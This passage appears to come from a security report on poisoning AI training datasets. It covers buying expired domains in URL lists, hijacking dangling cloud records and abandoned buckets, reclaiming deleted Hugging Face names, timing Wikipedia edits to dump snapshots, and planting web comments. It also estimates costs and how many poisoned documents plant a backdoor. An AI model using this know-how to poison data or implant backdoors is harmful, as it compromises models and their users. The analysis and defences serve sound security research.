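The attacker is not guaranteed a year of control. The simplest way to lose the domain is to stop renewing it. The registration then goes through the same stages as the orchard's did, and another buyer may pick it up. Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) describes buyers who collect expired malicious domains and redirect the remaining visitors to scams and malware. Once the domain has a new holder, a client that fetches the dataset gets whatever that holder chooses to return.

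A registrar or registry can also suspend a domain by placing it on hold. According to ICANN's *Registration Life Cycle v1*, a name on hold does not appear in the zone, the published directory that computers consult to find a domain's server. Image requests then fail even though the attacker's registration has not expired. False contact details are one possible reason for suspension, according to a registrar's guide, *Can you buy domain name forever*. A trademark complaint can also lead to suspension under the Uniform Rapid Suspension procedure, which Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle* treats as an exception to the normal stages.

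Trademark holders can challenge the registration, as Network Solutions, another registrar, tells its customers. If the domain expires during the dispute, the complainant may renew it. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP) and Expired Domain Deletion Policy (EDDP)* then requires the registrar to lock the name and put it on hold, so it stops working for both sides.

A former owner without a trademark has a much weaker position, because ICANN has no authority to return a lapsed name. When Infoblox missed the renewal of one of its own domains, for example, the new holder asked $40,000 for it. Infoblox declined, and the asking price has since risen above $52,000.

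Many former owners may not want their domains back or even know that someone else has them. Carlini and colleagues put a notice on the front page of each domain they bought, with an email address and an offer to return the domain to its original owner, but nobody wrote to them.

The authorities may disrupt only part of a large operation. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* describes a buyer that Infoblox calls Sable Squirrel, which controls more than 10,000 domains. Vietnamese authorities froze some of its main sites in February 2026 and charged 30 suspects in March, but the operation has continued to expand.

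Blocklists, by contrast, leave the domain running and stop only the networks that use them from reaching it. The best recent evidence on how many bad domains they catch comes from Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues in *Echoes of the Past* (2026). They built EchoLoc, a system that looks for malicious websites on re-registered domains, and ran it for 32 days in the summer of 2025. Of the 9,171 malicious domains they counted among those that Infoblox's customers had contacted, 3,841 (about 42%) were missing from Infoblox's existing threat data.

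A domain bought for dataset poisoning would be harder to catch than these. EchoLoc classifies a domain using a screenshot and the code of its website, and drops the domain if it has no website after a week. A poisoner doesn't need a website, only a server that answers requests for a few old image addresses. Visitors would see no scam to complain about, and someone who downloads 400 million pictures is unlikely to look at the wrong one. Early suspension therefore seems to be a small risk for a poisoner.

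### A search for real attacks

Anyone could have bought these domains for years, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether somebody already had. They looked for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset's release. They identified changes of owner from the last purchase date in WHOIS, the public register of domain registrations.

CC-3M was the better test, because the team had the original images. When they compared images by visual similarity, only one domain that had hosted more than ten of these images met both conditions. Its new owner was a squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. This was probably not meant as poisoning, but it had a similar effect, since anyone who downloaded CC-3M then would have stored the advertisement under the old captions. A stricter comparison of the exact files turned up two more domains, but both still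 belonged to their original owners, who had let the DNS record lapse and had re-encoded the images.

For LAION-400M, the team had only the CLIP vectors of the original images. They compared these with their own downloads from April and August 2022, and counted an image as modified if its similarity to the original was below 0.99. By August they counted 183 million images as modified, on 4.2 million of the list's 5.6 million domains. They examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most modified images, and found some for sale and some with redacted ownership records, but none that looked malicious.

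The search makes a large and careless attack on these two lists before late 2022 unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one. Suppose an attacker had spread 1,000 images evenly over 100 domains, none of them among the 700. If the team drew another 2,300 domains at random from the 4.2 million, the sample would have had only about a 5% chance of including any of the attacker's domains. In CC-3M, the attacker's ten images per domain would not have met the threshold of more than ten.

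The search would have missed other attacks for different reasons. The ownership test would find nothing if a website's existing owner replaced the images. An attacker could also design a picture that the similarity measure rates as close to the original, or return the replacement only to some visitors. The search also could not find poison that was online on LAION-400M domains only between the team's downloads. It did not cover the other eight lists or anything that happened after the study.

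### The market for expired domains in 2026

In the first half of 2026, Infoblox counted an average of 50,400 re-registrations of expired generic domains a day, or about 65,000 including the country-code domains it could observe. That comes to nearly 12 million in six months, about a fifth of all new registrations. The count leaves out names that registrars sold before deletion, because these usually keep their original creation date.

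Muzammil and colleagues found about 46,600 re-registrations a day in the summer of 2025, or 1.5 million over the 32 days they studied. The two counts are similar, but the increase may come partly from differences in method. The paper puts re-registrations at only 1% of 144.6 million "new registrations", while Infoblox puts them at a fifth. This difference probably arises because the 144.6 million is a count of registration records that the system processed, not of new domains. As a count of new domains, it would mean 4.5 million a day, many times what Infoblox's figures imply.

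Infoblox and Muzammil and colleagues focused on the people and company networks that still visit these domains, and did not examine whether the domains appear in training datasets. The most common malicious use they found was gambling, which accounted for 3,039 of the 3,841 malicious domains that EchoLoc newly identified. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many domains attackers have bought to poison datasets, but they do indicate how often a listed address might pass to someone with no interest in preserving its images.

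Many of the domains are too young to appear on the older lists. Muzammil and colleagues report that more than half of the re-registered domains were first registered in 2023 or later. LAION had finished filtering the data for LAION-5B by January 2022, so its list can't include those domains. This leaves fewer than about 23,000 re-registrations a day that could affect LAION-5B, and most of these probably never hosted a listed image. Newer lists could include the younger domains.

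A few domains matter much more than the average because many websites store files on them. The most heavily queried malicious domain in the EchoLoc study had been part of a content delivery network, which stores files for many websites. It expired in July 2025, and Infoblox's customers sent it more than 2.2 million queries across 15,225 subdomains before and after its re-registration. Infoblox describes a similar domain that had returned nothing for years until a criminal group bought it in February 2026 and began sending visitors of major media websites to malware. A URL list records where each image file is stored, which may be on such a network rather than on the website that shows the image. In that case, one lapsed registration could give an attacker control of images from many websites.

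The trade's effect on the price of poisoning is less clear. Infoblox estimates that Sable Squirrel has spent over $7 million on its domains, or very roughly $700 each. The company explains in *7 million in expired domains fuel a streaming empire* that such buyers pay for a long, clean history. To poison a dataset, an attacker needs only a domain that appears often enough on the list, not one with a good reputation or many human visitors. Commercial buyers may take some useful domains off the market, but they probably leave many of the cheap ones.

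## Control through cloud resources, storage names and user accounts

An attacker can also take over a listed address while the original owner keeps the domain. Suppose the orchard is still in business and renews its domain every year, but keeps its photographs on rented cloud storage. To make the storage look like part of its own site, the orchard creates a DNS record that sends visitors of one subdomain to the cloud provider. Later it cancels the storage but forgets to delete the record. An attacker who then obtains the released storage from the provider controls what the photograph's address returns.

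A dangling record is a DNS record that still points to a cloud resource its owner has released. In *Can I Take Your Subdomain?*, Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues (2020) suggest that owners likely overlook such records because the person who releases the resource may never tell the person who looks after the domain, or because the resource expires on its own without anyone noticing. The researchers found 887 domains among the 50,000 most popular with weaknesses an attacker could exploit in practice.

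The attacker's powers depend on the resource. A rented server gives full control, so the attacker could show one picture to dataset downloaders and another to everyone else. Plain file storage only lets the attacker publish files, but that is enough to replace an image.

### Chosen names and pooled IP addresses

Many cloud services let the customer choose a name for a resource and build its web address from that name. If the orchard calls its storage "orchard-photos", the provider combines that name with its own domain to form the address, and the orchard's DNS record is an alias for that address. Anyone can look up the DNS record and read the name. Once the orchard deletes the resource, the provider may give "orchard-photos" to the next customer who asks for it, in which case an attacker needs only one attempt to get it.

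A rented server usually gets its IP address from the provider's pool, and the customer can't choose which one. An attacker who wants a host's old IP address has to rent and release servers until it comes up. If the pool has 100,000 free addresses and each draw is random, this takes 100,000 draws on average. An attacker who can use any of 1,000 addresses in the pool needs only about 100 draws.

Security researchers worried for years about abandoned IP addresses. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 study that counted over 700,000 domains pointing to unused cloud IP addresses. Such counts are uncertain because they rely on pings and similar probes to decide whether anyone is using an address. When Frieß and colleagues compared methods, only 72% of cloud-hosted names answered a ping, while 89% answered a normal web request, so pings alone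 would make too many resources look abandoned.

### Three years of observed hijacks

Frieß and colleagues write that earlier researchers had counted dangling records but had not shown that attackers used them. In January 2020 the team started monitoring 1,508,273 domains and subdomains that pointed to cloud services. The names came from governments, universities, large companies and popular websites. Over three years the list grew to 3,101,992 names. Every week the team downloaded each site's start page. If they could not tell from that page whether someone had hijacked the site, they also downloaded its sitemap, a file that lists the site's pages for search engines.

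The main difficulty was telling hijacks from ordinary changes, since owners often redesign their websites. The first clue came from some subdomains of large organisations, which went offline for a while and then returned with nearly the same "under maintenance" page in various languages. Thousands of other pages were hidden behind it.

The team then looked for groups of unrelated sites that changed in the same way within a short time. They read the new pages manually and extracted signatures, such as gambling keywords, a particular script, a sudden jump in sitemap size or the misspelling "Comming soon". They discarded any signature that also matched websites they knew to be harmless.

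In 89% of the groups in which at least two domains showed the same change, the domains had at least two different registrars and owners. For those groups, this rules out the remaining innocent explanation, that a single registrar managing many unused domains changed all their pages at once.

Frieß and colleagues report 20,904 hijacks of 17,698 unique names, so attackers presumably took some names more than once. The hijacked names make up about 0.6% of those the researchers monitored. Microsoft's Azure cloud hosted more than half of the malicious content. Every hijack they found involved a resource whose name the user could choose. None involved an IP address from a pool, although the monitoring covered records that point directly to cloud IP addresses. They also found no hijacks on Google Cloud, which they say assigns random subdomains.

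This is good evidence that attackers choose methods that are cheap and certain to work, at least when they want to publish web pages. About 75% of the malicious pages contained search-engine spam, which uses the reputation of a university's or company's domain to push other content up the search results. Much of the spam advertised gambling. The team found almost no malware.

The study can't show whether anyone used these hijacks to poison datasets. The signatures came from start pages and sitemaps, so they would have missed a hijacker who only served images, just as EchoLoc would. They would also have missed a quiet takeover of an IP address.

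### How long the hijacks lasted

Frieß and colleagues measured each hijack from the first page they recognised as malicious to the DNS record with which the owner fixed the problem. Many ended within 15 days, but more than a third lasted over 65 days, and some more than a year.

By this definition, a hijack ends when the owner corrects the record, so a hijack that the owner never fixed has no end date. The attacker's actual period of control may have been longer or shorter than the measured one. The attacker could have held the resource for weeks before publishing anything, and because the team checked weekly, it could have noticed a new page several days late. The attacker could also have given up the resource long before the owner corrected the record. The team told more than 300 organisations about hijacks, which probably shortened some of them.

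A poisoner might keep control for longer than these spammers, whose sites averaged 31,810 pages each, all meant to appear in search results under the victim's name. Security vendors seem unlikely to report the hijacking, since they missed nearly all of the spam sites. When Frieß and colleagues checked the hijacked names on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from antivirus companies, at least one vendor had flagged 135 of them, and two or more had flagged only 18.

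Listed addresses that begin with "https" are riskier for the attacker, who needs a valid certificate for the hijacked subdomain if the client's downloader checks certificates. Getting one is easy, and 18% of the hijacked names had one. But certificate authorities record new certificates in public logs, and an owner who monitors those logs typically gets an alert within a few hours. An alert could end a hijack very quickly at a well-run company, but the logs would do little for an organisation that has forgotten the subdomain and doesn't monitor them.

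### Abandoned storage buckets

A bucket is a named container for files in a cloud storage service such as Amazon S3. Many websites link to the files at the bucket's own address and don't create a DNS record for it. For an S3 bucket, the listed address is then under Amazon's domain, which will not expire, and Amazon supplies the certificate.

If the website's owner deletes the bucket and an attacker registers the same name, the owner has no record to correct, and only the provider can end the attacker's control. An abandoned bucket is therefore more like an expired domain than a dangling record, except that a bucket has no annual renewal date.

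In February 2025, watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* described how the security company registered about 150 abandoned S3 buckets that had once belonged to governments, companies and software projects. The company entered the names into Amazon's form and did not have to compete for them. The experiment cost a little over $400, including logging, or less than $3 a bucket.

In two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests. Most of watchTowr's examples are requests for software and updates, and the company did not look for dataset downloads. The results still show how long automatic requests can continue after an owner stops using a bucket. One software project removed a bucket from its documentation in March 2015, and machines were still requesting its files more than nine years later. Another bucket had served a social network that shut down in 2021, and almost 3,000 IP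 addresses still requested the network's app or updates. URL lists can also cause requests to continue after an owner has stopped using the listed addresses.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) took over almost all of the 150 buckets and withdrew their names from use. This protects anyone who still requests files from those buckets, but it doesn't stop attackers from registering other bucket names.

In March 2026 AWS introduced a more general remedy, bucket names that belong to a single customer account (*Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026). If the customer deletes such a bucket, nobody else can take its name, according to AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces*. The older names are in a global namespace shared by all customers, and when someone deletes one of those buckets, anyone can claim its name.

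The new names are optional, and AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* still describes the global namespace as the default. They also don't protect existing lists. Customers can't rename a bucket, so moving to a protected name means creating a new bucket with a new address, while the list still points to the old one. AWS says the safest approach is to keep the old bucket indefinitely, even if it is empty. A client that requests an image from an empty bucket gets an error instead of a poisoned image. But this relies on owners keeping buckets they no longer need, and a business that closes down is unlikely to keep a cloud account to protect other people's datasets.

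In June 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned that an attacker who deletes someone's bucket can recreate it under the same name in another account. The team called this a design flaw common across cloud providers, but had not seen anyone exploit it.

### Reused account names

On many websites for sharing code, models and datasets, addresses begin with the name of the user or organisation. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 (2025), showed that this creates the same weakness on Hugging Face. When an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the name again and upload a different model under the old address.

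When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, users sometimes get a warning because its model is unavailable until an attacker registers the old name and recreates it. If the organisation first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so downloads continue to work after the old account is deleted. But if someone else then registers the old name and recreates the model, that copy takes priority over the redirect. Users receive the attacker's version without having changed anything or seen an error.

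To test this, the researchers searched the model catalogues of two large cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both still offered Hugging Face models whose original authors had deleted their accounts. For each platform, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing code that gave them access to any machine running the model. The attack worked on both platforms, and they removed the code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that referred to models under names anyone could claim.

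After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue every day and blocking models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. The researchers recommend that users request a specific revision of a model instead of the latest one, or keep a copy on storage they control.

The tests covered only models, but Hugging Face also identifies datasets by account and name, so the same takeover would presumably work on them. Taking over a dataset could do more damage than controlling an image host, because an attacker who controls the repository that holds a URL list can rewrite its captions and add new addresses. The owner of a listed domain can't do either. If the repository contains the images themselves, the attacker doesn't need the original hosts.

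The address of an individual image can also depend on an account name. GitHub, for instance, gives each user a website under a subdomain that contains the username. Frieß and colleagues expect many hijacks on the blogging service WordPress because its users also choose their own subdomains, but the study's data didn't include WordPress. A freely chosen name is a risk only if the service lets someone else take it after the first user leaves.

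### Replacing a file from an existing account

An account holder, like the owner of a listed website, can replace their own images without taking anything over, as long as the new file appears at the old address.

Whether this works depends on how the service builds its addresses. On ordinary web hosting and in storage buckets, the address contains a folder and file name that the user picked. Uploading another file with the same name replaces the first one, unless the owner has locked it. Other services give every upload a new random identifier or calculate the address from the file's contents. A new picture then gets a new address, while the old address returns the original picture or, after a deletion, an error, so the account holder can remove an image from the dataset but can't replace it.

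There seems to be no survey of which design the popular image hosts use, so the share of a typical list that account holders could replace is unknown. A maintainer can test a host by uploading a picture, replacing it and requesting the original address again. Repeating the request a day or so later makes the test more reliable, because many services keep temporary copies and may send the old picture for a while.

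A service can also change its rules, and random identifiers offer no protection if its whole domain changes hands.

### How these hosts compare with an owned domain

The last column of the table applies the earlier control-time model to download rates of 10 and 2 a month.

| Means of control | Addresses covered | Cost | Time held | What ends control | Average downloads caught, at 10 / 2 a month |
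|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain | All on the domain and its subdomains | Under $60 a year for at least 0.01% of a list | One year, renewable | Non-renewal, suspension or a dispute | 120 / 24 in a year |
| Dangling record, chosen name | All on the subdomains that point to the resource | The provider's hosting fee | Often under 15 days, but over 65 days for more than a third | The owner corrects the record | 5 / 1 in 15 days; 22 / 4.3 in 65 days |
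| Dangling record, pooled IP address | All on the names that point to the IP address | Fees for repeated rentals | Unknown, since Frieß and colleagues saw no cases | The owner corrects the record, or the attacker stops renting | Unknown |
| Abandoned bucket | All files in the bucket | Under $3 for watchTowr's two-month test | No fixed limit | The provider withdraws the name | 20 / 4 in two months; 120 / 24 in a year |
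| Reused account name on a hub | Everything under that name | Creating an account | No fixed limit | The hub removes the account | Unknown, because the rates are for image hosts |
| Existing account with replaceable files | The holder's own files | Nothing extra | As long as the account exists | The service closes the account or deletes the files | 10 / 2 for each month held |

An abandoned storage bucket seems the best value in the table, but the attacker first has to find one that appears often enough in the dataset's list of URLs. For expired domains, researchers have at least measured how many images are hosted on domains that an attacker could buy.

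A 15-day hijack is almost always long enough to catch at least one download of a list that is downloaded 10 times a month. But some of the hijacks that ended "within 15 days" must have been much shorter. The chance that a download begins during a two-day hijack is only 49%. One machine needs about 3.5 days to download LAION-400M, so a client using a single machine would receive at most 57% of the attacker's images in those two days.

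Later copies of a dataset also contain less poison because some hijacks end before others. Suppose an attacker controls 3,000 listed images, spread evenly over 30 hijacked subdomains, and a third of the hijacks last longer than 65 days. A client who downloads the images in the first few days may get nearly all 3,000. A client who starts in the tenth week gets about 1,000, or fewer if more owners correct their records during the download. An attacker who needs 1,000 images in a late copy must therefore start with about 3,000. An attacker who instead registers expired domains for a year can usually expect to keep nearly all of them.

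The shorter window is much less reliable for a list that few people download. If a list is downloaded in full only once every two months on average, 15 days of control has a 22% chance of catching a download, 65 days has a 66% chance, and a full year has a chance of over 99%.

Hijacking is also a poor way to target one particular client, since even a 65-day hijack has only an 18% chance of catching a client that downloads the dataset once a year. To cover the whole year, the attacker would need about six such hijacks in a row, or more than twenty lasting 15 days, each controlling enough of the listed images. Registering one suitable expired domain is far simpler, and an abandoned bucket could work just as well if the provider never intervenes.

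### How many dataset addresses are exposed

Nobody seems to have measured how many addresses on URL lists depend on dangling records, abandoned buckets or released account names. Carlini and colleagues' figures for expired domains don't measure this, because they are based on failed DNS lookups. A lookup still succeeds when a record points to a released IP address, and it succeeds for the shared Amazon domain in a bucket's address whether or not the bucket exists. Their count of expired domains may include some dangling aliases, because a lookup can fail when the alias's target has disappeared, but those would not have counted as buyable, since no registrar sells them.

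The 0.6% of names that Frieß and colleagues found to be hijacked is not a substitute either. The names in their study belonged mostly to large organisations and popular websites, while a list such as LAION-400M draws images from millions of domains, many of them probably small. They also counted names rather than images, and one bucket or subdomain can hold thousands of images.

A maintainer could make the count with fairly simple tools by following each listed host's DNS records to the cloud provider and sending an ordinary web request to see whether the resource still exists. Amazon's storage service, for example, returns a specific error for a missing bucket, which distinguishes it from a deleted file. As with expired domains, the count would miss anything that someone else has already registered. The results would also be a list of targets, so the maintainer should publish only the totals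 and remove the exposed addresses from the dataset.

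## Brief control before Wikipedia snapshots and web crawls

An attacker who hijacks a subdomain has to keep control of it until a client downloads the listed images, but frontrunning poisoning needs only minutes of control if the attacker knows roughly when the curator will copy the page. On Wikipedia, the attacker doesn't have to buy a domain or rent a server, since anyone can edit an article.

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and offers its dumps instead, so people who train models on it mostly use the same few copies. According to Carlini and colleagues, English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much broader dataset.

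### Why capture times were predictable in 2022

In 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each snapshot took nearly a day, so an attacker who knew only the date could not tell what time a particular article would be copied.

Three facts narrowed down when a snapshot would reach a given article. Wikimedia published live statistics on each snapshot, including its start time. The software went through the articles in a fixed order, with several jobs each handling its own block of article numbers. Each job also ran at nearly the same speed from one snapshot to the next, so if it reached an article seven hours into one snapshot, it would reach that article about seven hours into the next.

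The dumps do not record when the software copied each article, so Carlini and colleagues could only narrow each copying time to an interval and could not check their predictions directly. Their estimates for past snapshots were on average no more than 27 minutes from the far end of that interval, and most of their predictions for the next snapshot were within about 30 minutes of the time they later reconstructed. Adding the two errors, they concluded that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the true copying time, on average.

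An attacker who knew exactly when a page would be copied would need an edit to survive for only seconds. If the attacker's estimate could be off by up to an hour, the attacker would have to make the edit early to be safe, and it would have to survive for longer.

### How long bad edits survive

The team used past edits to estimate how quickly Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism, because they considered it unethical to vandalise pages themselves. They searched the comments on all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for words that usually mark a reversion, then measured the time between each reversion and the edit just before it.

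| Time since the edit | Share of reversions that took longer |
|---|---:|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 32% |
| 1 day | about 10% |

Editors undo half of these changes almost at once, but a minority stay for hours or days, which raises the mean to 2.5 hours. Judging by these figures, an attacker's edit made an hour before the software copies the article has about a one-in-three chance of being in the copy.

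The measured delays could be too short or too long. If the bad edit was not the last one before the reversion, the true delay was longer than measured. The data also omit edits that nobody ever reverted, which are the kind a poisoner would want to make. However, the data include reversions of honest edits that someone disagreed with, and editors may take longer to revert those than obvious vandalism.

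### What the 6.5% estimate means

An edit timed to enter a Wikipedia snapshot can fail if the attacker makes it too late, after the software has copied the article, or too early, so that an editor reverts it before the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated how often an edit would avoid both problems by conservatively estimating the chance of success for each article and averaging the results.

Suppose the true copying time lies somewhere between *ℓ* and *h*, and the attacker edits at time *e*. Let *R*(*x*) be the share of reversions that editors make within a time *x*. The chance of success is then taken as

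0 if *e* > *ℓ*, and 1 − *R*(*h* − *e*) otherwise.

The average over English Wikipedia was 6.5%. This is far below the one-in-three chance above, mainly because the calculation uses the worst case at both ends of the interval. Suppose the software copied an article at some point between 10:00 and 10:50. An edit at 10:10 counts as too late, even though the software may not have copied the article until 10:40. An edit at 9:50 counts only if it stays in place until 10:50, even though the software may have copied the article at 10:05. The real chance for a single edit was therefore probably higher than 6.5%.

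The calculation also allows only one attempt per article, while a determined attacker could restore the text after each reversion. However, it may overstate the attacker's success in one respect, because the team corrected a bias in their predictions by shifting all the edits by a constant amount, and they chose the best shift with hindsight. They think an attacker could have come close to that shift by studying more old snapshots.

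More importantly, the estimate ignores Wikipedia's defences against mass editing. An attacker who tried to change every article would run into account and IP blocks and limits on the number of edits. The 6.5% is therefore a better estimate of the chance that one edit to a random article reaches the dump than of the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. At that rate, placing 250 poisoned documents, the number that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor, would take about 3,850 edits on the day of the snapshot, or about 780 at the one-in-three rate. Even 780 bad edits in a day might attract attention, and editors would probably notice gibberish faster than the average bad edit.

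### Smaller Wikipedias

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 of the 39 non-English languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset often used to train multilingual models. The estimated share of articles an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one.

A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy, so its copying times can vary less. It also changes less between snapshots, which keeps the copying speed steadier. At the highest rate, where 25.3% of an attacker's edits end up in the snapshot, the attacker would need about 1,000 edits to place 250 documents.

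The lowest estimates do not show that those editions are safe. The team worked out copying times from edits, so where people edit rarely, the interval between *ℓ* and *h* is wide and the cautious estimate is very small, as happened with Slovak and Slovenian. An attacker with a better way of finding the copying time would not face the same uncertainty.

These editions also have more influence on the models trained on them. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained only on the 104 largest Wikipedias, while an English model can be trained on much more text from other sources.

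### Two defences based on timing

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes that would require an attacker's edit to last longer. One is to copy the articles in random order. If a snapshot takes 24 hours and the attacker can't tell when each article will be copied, an edit made at the start that lasts *D* hours has a *D*/24 chance of being included. Reverted edits last 2.5 hours on average, so the average chance is 2.5/24, or about 10%. Random order would protect roughly 90% of articles against a single edit each.

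The remaining 10% is higher than the 6.5% estimate for the existing system, but the two are not comparable because the 6.5% is a deliberately low bound on the attacker's success. It is fairer to compare the 10% with the 32% chance that an edit survives for an hour, which random order would cut by about two thirds. The mean of 2.5 hours may also be slightly too low. If a tenth of reversions take more than a day, they alone add at least 2.4 hours to the mean, and another fifth, which take between an hour and a day, add at least 0.2 hours more.

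Repeated edits are a more serious weakness. Taking snapshots of articles in random order gives little protection against an attacker with many accounts, who could put the text back each time an editor removed it and so keep it online for much of the day.

The other defence is to hold the copied articles for a day before publishing them and apply any reversions that trusted editors make in that time. The team estimates that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The curator has to accept late changes only from trusted editors, since otherwise an attacker could use the wait to delete good text or restore bad text that had been reverted.

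Holding the copy therefore seems the better choice. It leaves about as many single edits in place as random order does, but it also works against persistent attackers, though it delays publication by a day. Neither defence helps when nobody notices the edit, and an attacker could avoid notice by choosing articles that few people watch or by making small changes that look reasonable to a human reader.

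### How Wikimedia makes its dumps now

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before Carlini and colleagues published their findings. Wikimedia has since changed how it makes its dumps, though apparently to make them more stable rather than to prevent poisoning.

The main change came in January 2026. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, records the decision to end the mid-month snapshots and publish files from a new system beside the old ones. The run due on 20 January never started, which surprised some regular users. Wikimedia marked the old files of all current pages and of the full edit history as deprecated. But the old system still produces the file that contains mainly articles, which is the obvious one to train on, and Wikimedia has no plan to move it to the new system.

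The new system builds its files from an intermediate table that Wikimedia keeps for internal use, rather than going through the articles on the day of the snapshot. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, this table holds the current version of every page on every Wikimedia wiki. Wikimedia updates it once a day, processing about 25 terabytes each time. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, a separate job looks for versions that the system missed or recorded wrongly and repairs them. This keeps the table consistent with Wikipedia's database, but the job does not wait for editors to remove bad text.

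None of these descriptions mentions random order or a holding period, and Wikimedia does not seem to have announced either. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 measurements, so it is unclear how predictable the articles file still is. The attack could become simpler for the new files, because if one daily update fixes the version of every page, an attacker has to predict only one time instead of one for each article. The difficulty would depend on how regular the update is, and the published tasks do not give its exact cut-off.

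The monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer chances, since missing one snapshot means waiting a month for the next. But each snapshot also remains the latest one for longer, so a successful attack reaches everyone who downloads the latest snapshot during that month.

Clients can apply a similar defence if they use the full edit history, which records the time of every edit. For each article, a client could take the latest version that stood for at least a day before someone changed it. Or it could take the version that was live on a randomly chosen past date, since an attacker could not have predicted the date. But The Anome complained in *SQL metadata files problem* that the full history files contain terabytes of text, far more than a volunteer who runs a small editing program can handle.

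### Crawls without a timetable

Wikipedia's dumps are unusual because outsiders could predict when the software would copy each article. General web crawls have no public timetable for each page. Common Crawl publishes releases roughly monthly, but an outsider can't predict when, or even whether, its crawler will visit a particular blog post. A page in one release may be missing from the next. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Common Crawl might have similar weaknesses, but they measured only Wikipedia's.

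Suppose the attacker has no timetable for the crawl, and the crawler visits a page exactly once in 30 days, at a random time. Text that stays online for *T* days then has a *T*/30 chance of being there during the visit.

| Time online | Chance of capture | Web pages needed for 250 captures, on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 0.01% | 2.2 million |
| 1 hour | 0.14% | 180,000 |
| 1 day | 3.3% | 7,500 |
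| 15 days | 50% | 500 |
| 30 days | 100% | 250 |

An attacker who can't predict when the crawler will visit has to keep the text online for weeks or place it on many pages. If the crawler visits only a third of the pages in a given month, the attacker needs three times as many pages. The last column counts captured pages, but developers discard most of these before training.

### Comments on other people's websites

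An attacker can place text on many pages without owning them by posting comments. The best evidence on this route comes from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Its HalfLife method estimates the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a language model's training data. It multiplies the probabilities that the page accepts outside text, that the text survives when software extracts the readable part of the page, and that the page then passes the developers' filters.

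They looked for signs of a comment system on 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found them on 3.4%. In the stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, which were short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset from the Allen Institute for AI.

Out of 100,000 crawled pages, their rates imply the following:

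- About 3,400 have comments.
- In about 2,440 of these (71.9%), the planted comment survives text extraction.
- About 700 of those pages pass simple rules on matters such as length, repetition and blocked addresses.
- About 280 of those also pass the English-language filter.
- About 134 of those also pass the quality filter.

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the overall chance is about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which does not match the paper's calculation.

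The filters judge whole pages, so whether a planted comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% of pages with poisoned ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds to help them get through, but this made no significant difference.

At 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset has to try roughly 190,000 pages. That total includes pages without comments, and an attacker who skips those has to post only about 6,300 comments. In a separate count, however, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted posts without an account. If the attacker can use only such pages, and they pass the later steps at the same rate as the others, the total rises from 190,000 pages to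 about 820,000.

Graf and colleagues also looked at automated advertising, where anyone can pay to put content on other people's pages. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, which stores a page's code without running the scripts needed to load the advertisements.

### What the comment study leaves out

Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment system, and simulated the rest without posting on real websites. They put the poisoned comments straight into stored pages, so every comment was in place when the page was crawled. The study therefore doesn't measure whether moderators or spam filters would have removed the comments first, or whether the crawler would have returned to the page after an attacker posted there.

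A comment has to stay online until the crawler returns to its page. If the crawler returns to half of the pages before the next release, and half of the comments on those pages are still online when it does, the attacker would need about 25,000 comments instead of 6,300. Few comments might last that long on a busy, well-moderated site, though they could stay for years on a neglected blog. The comments that the team replaced had evidently stayed online until the crawl, but this is little evidence of how long comments from an automated campaign would last.

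The figure of 250 also doesn't apply well to this route, because it comes from the gibberish backdoor and some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried such rewriting on a similar attack, the trigger and the garbled answer survived in only 1.2% of documents, while fluent claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

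They trained models on claims of this second kind, but with much more poison, at least 0.001% of the training text. At that lowest level, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the company the poison promoted in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After further training to follow instructions, the rates were 53.6% and 51.3%. The test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

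For a model of that size, 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 10,000 comments. At the measured survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get 10,000 into the dataset, even if no moderator removed any. Smaller amounts might also work, but the team did not test them.

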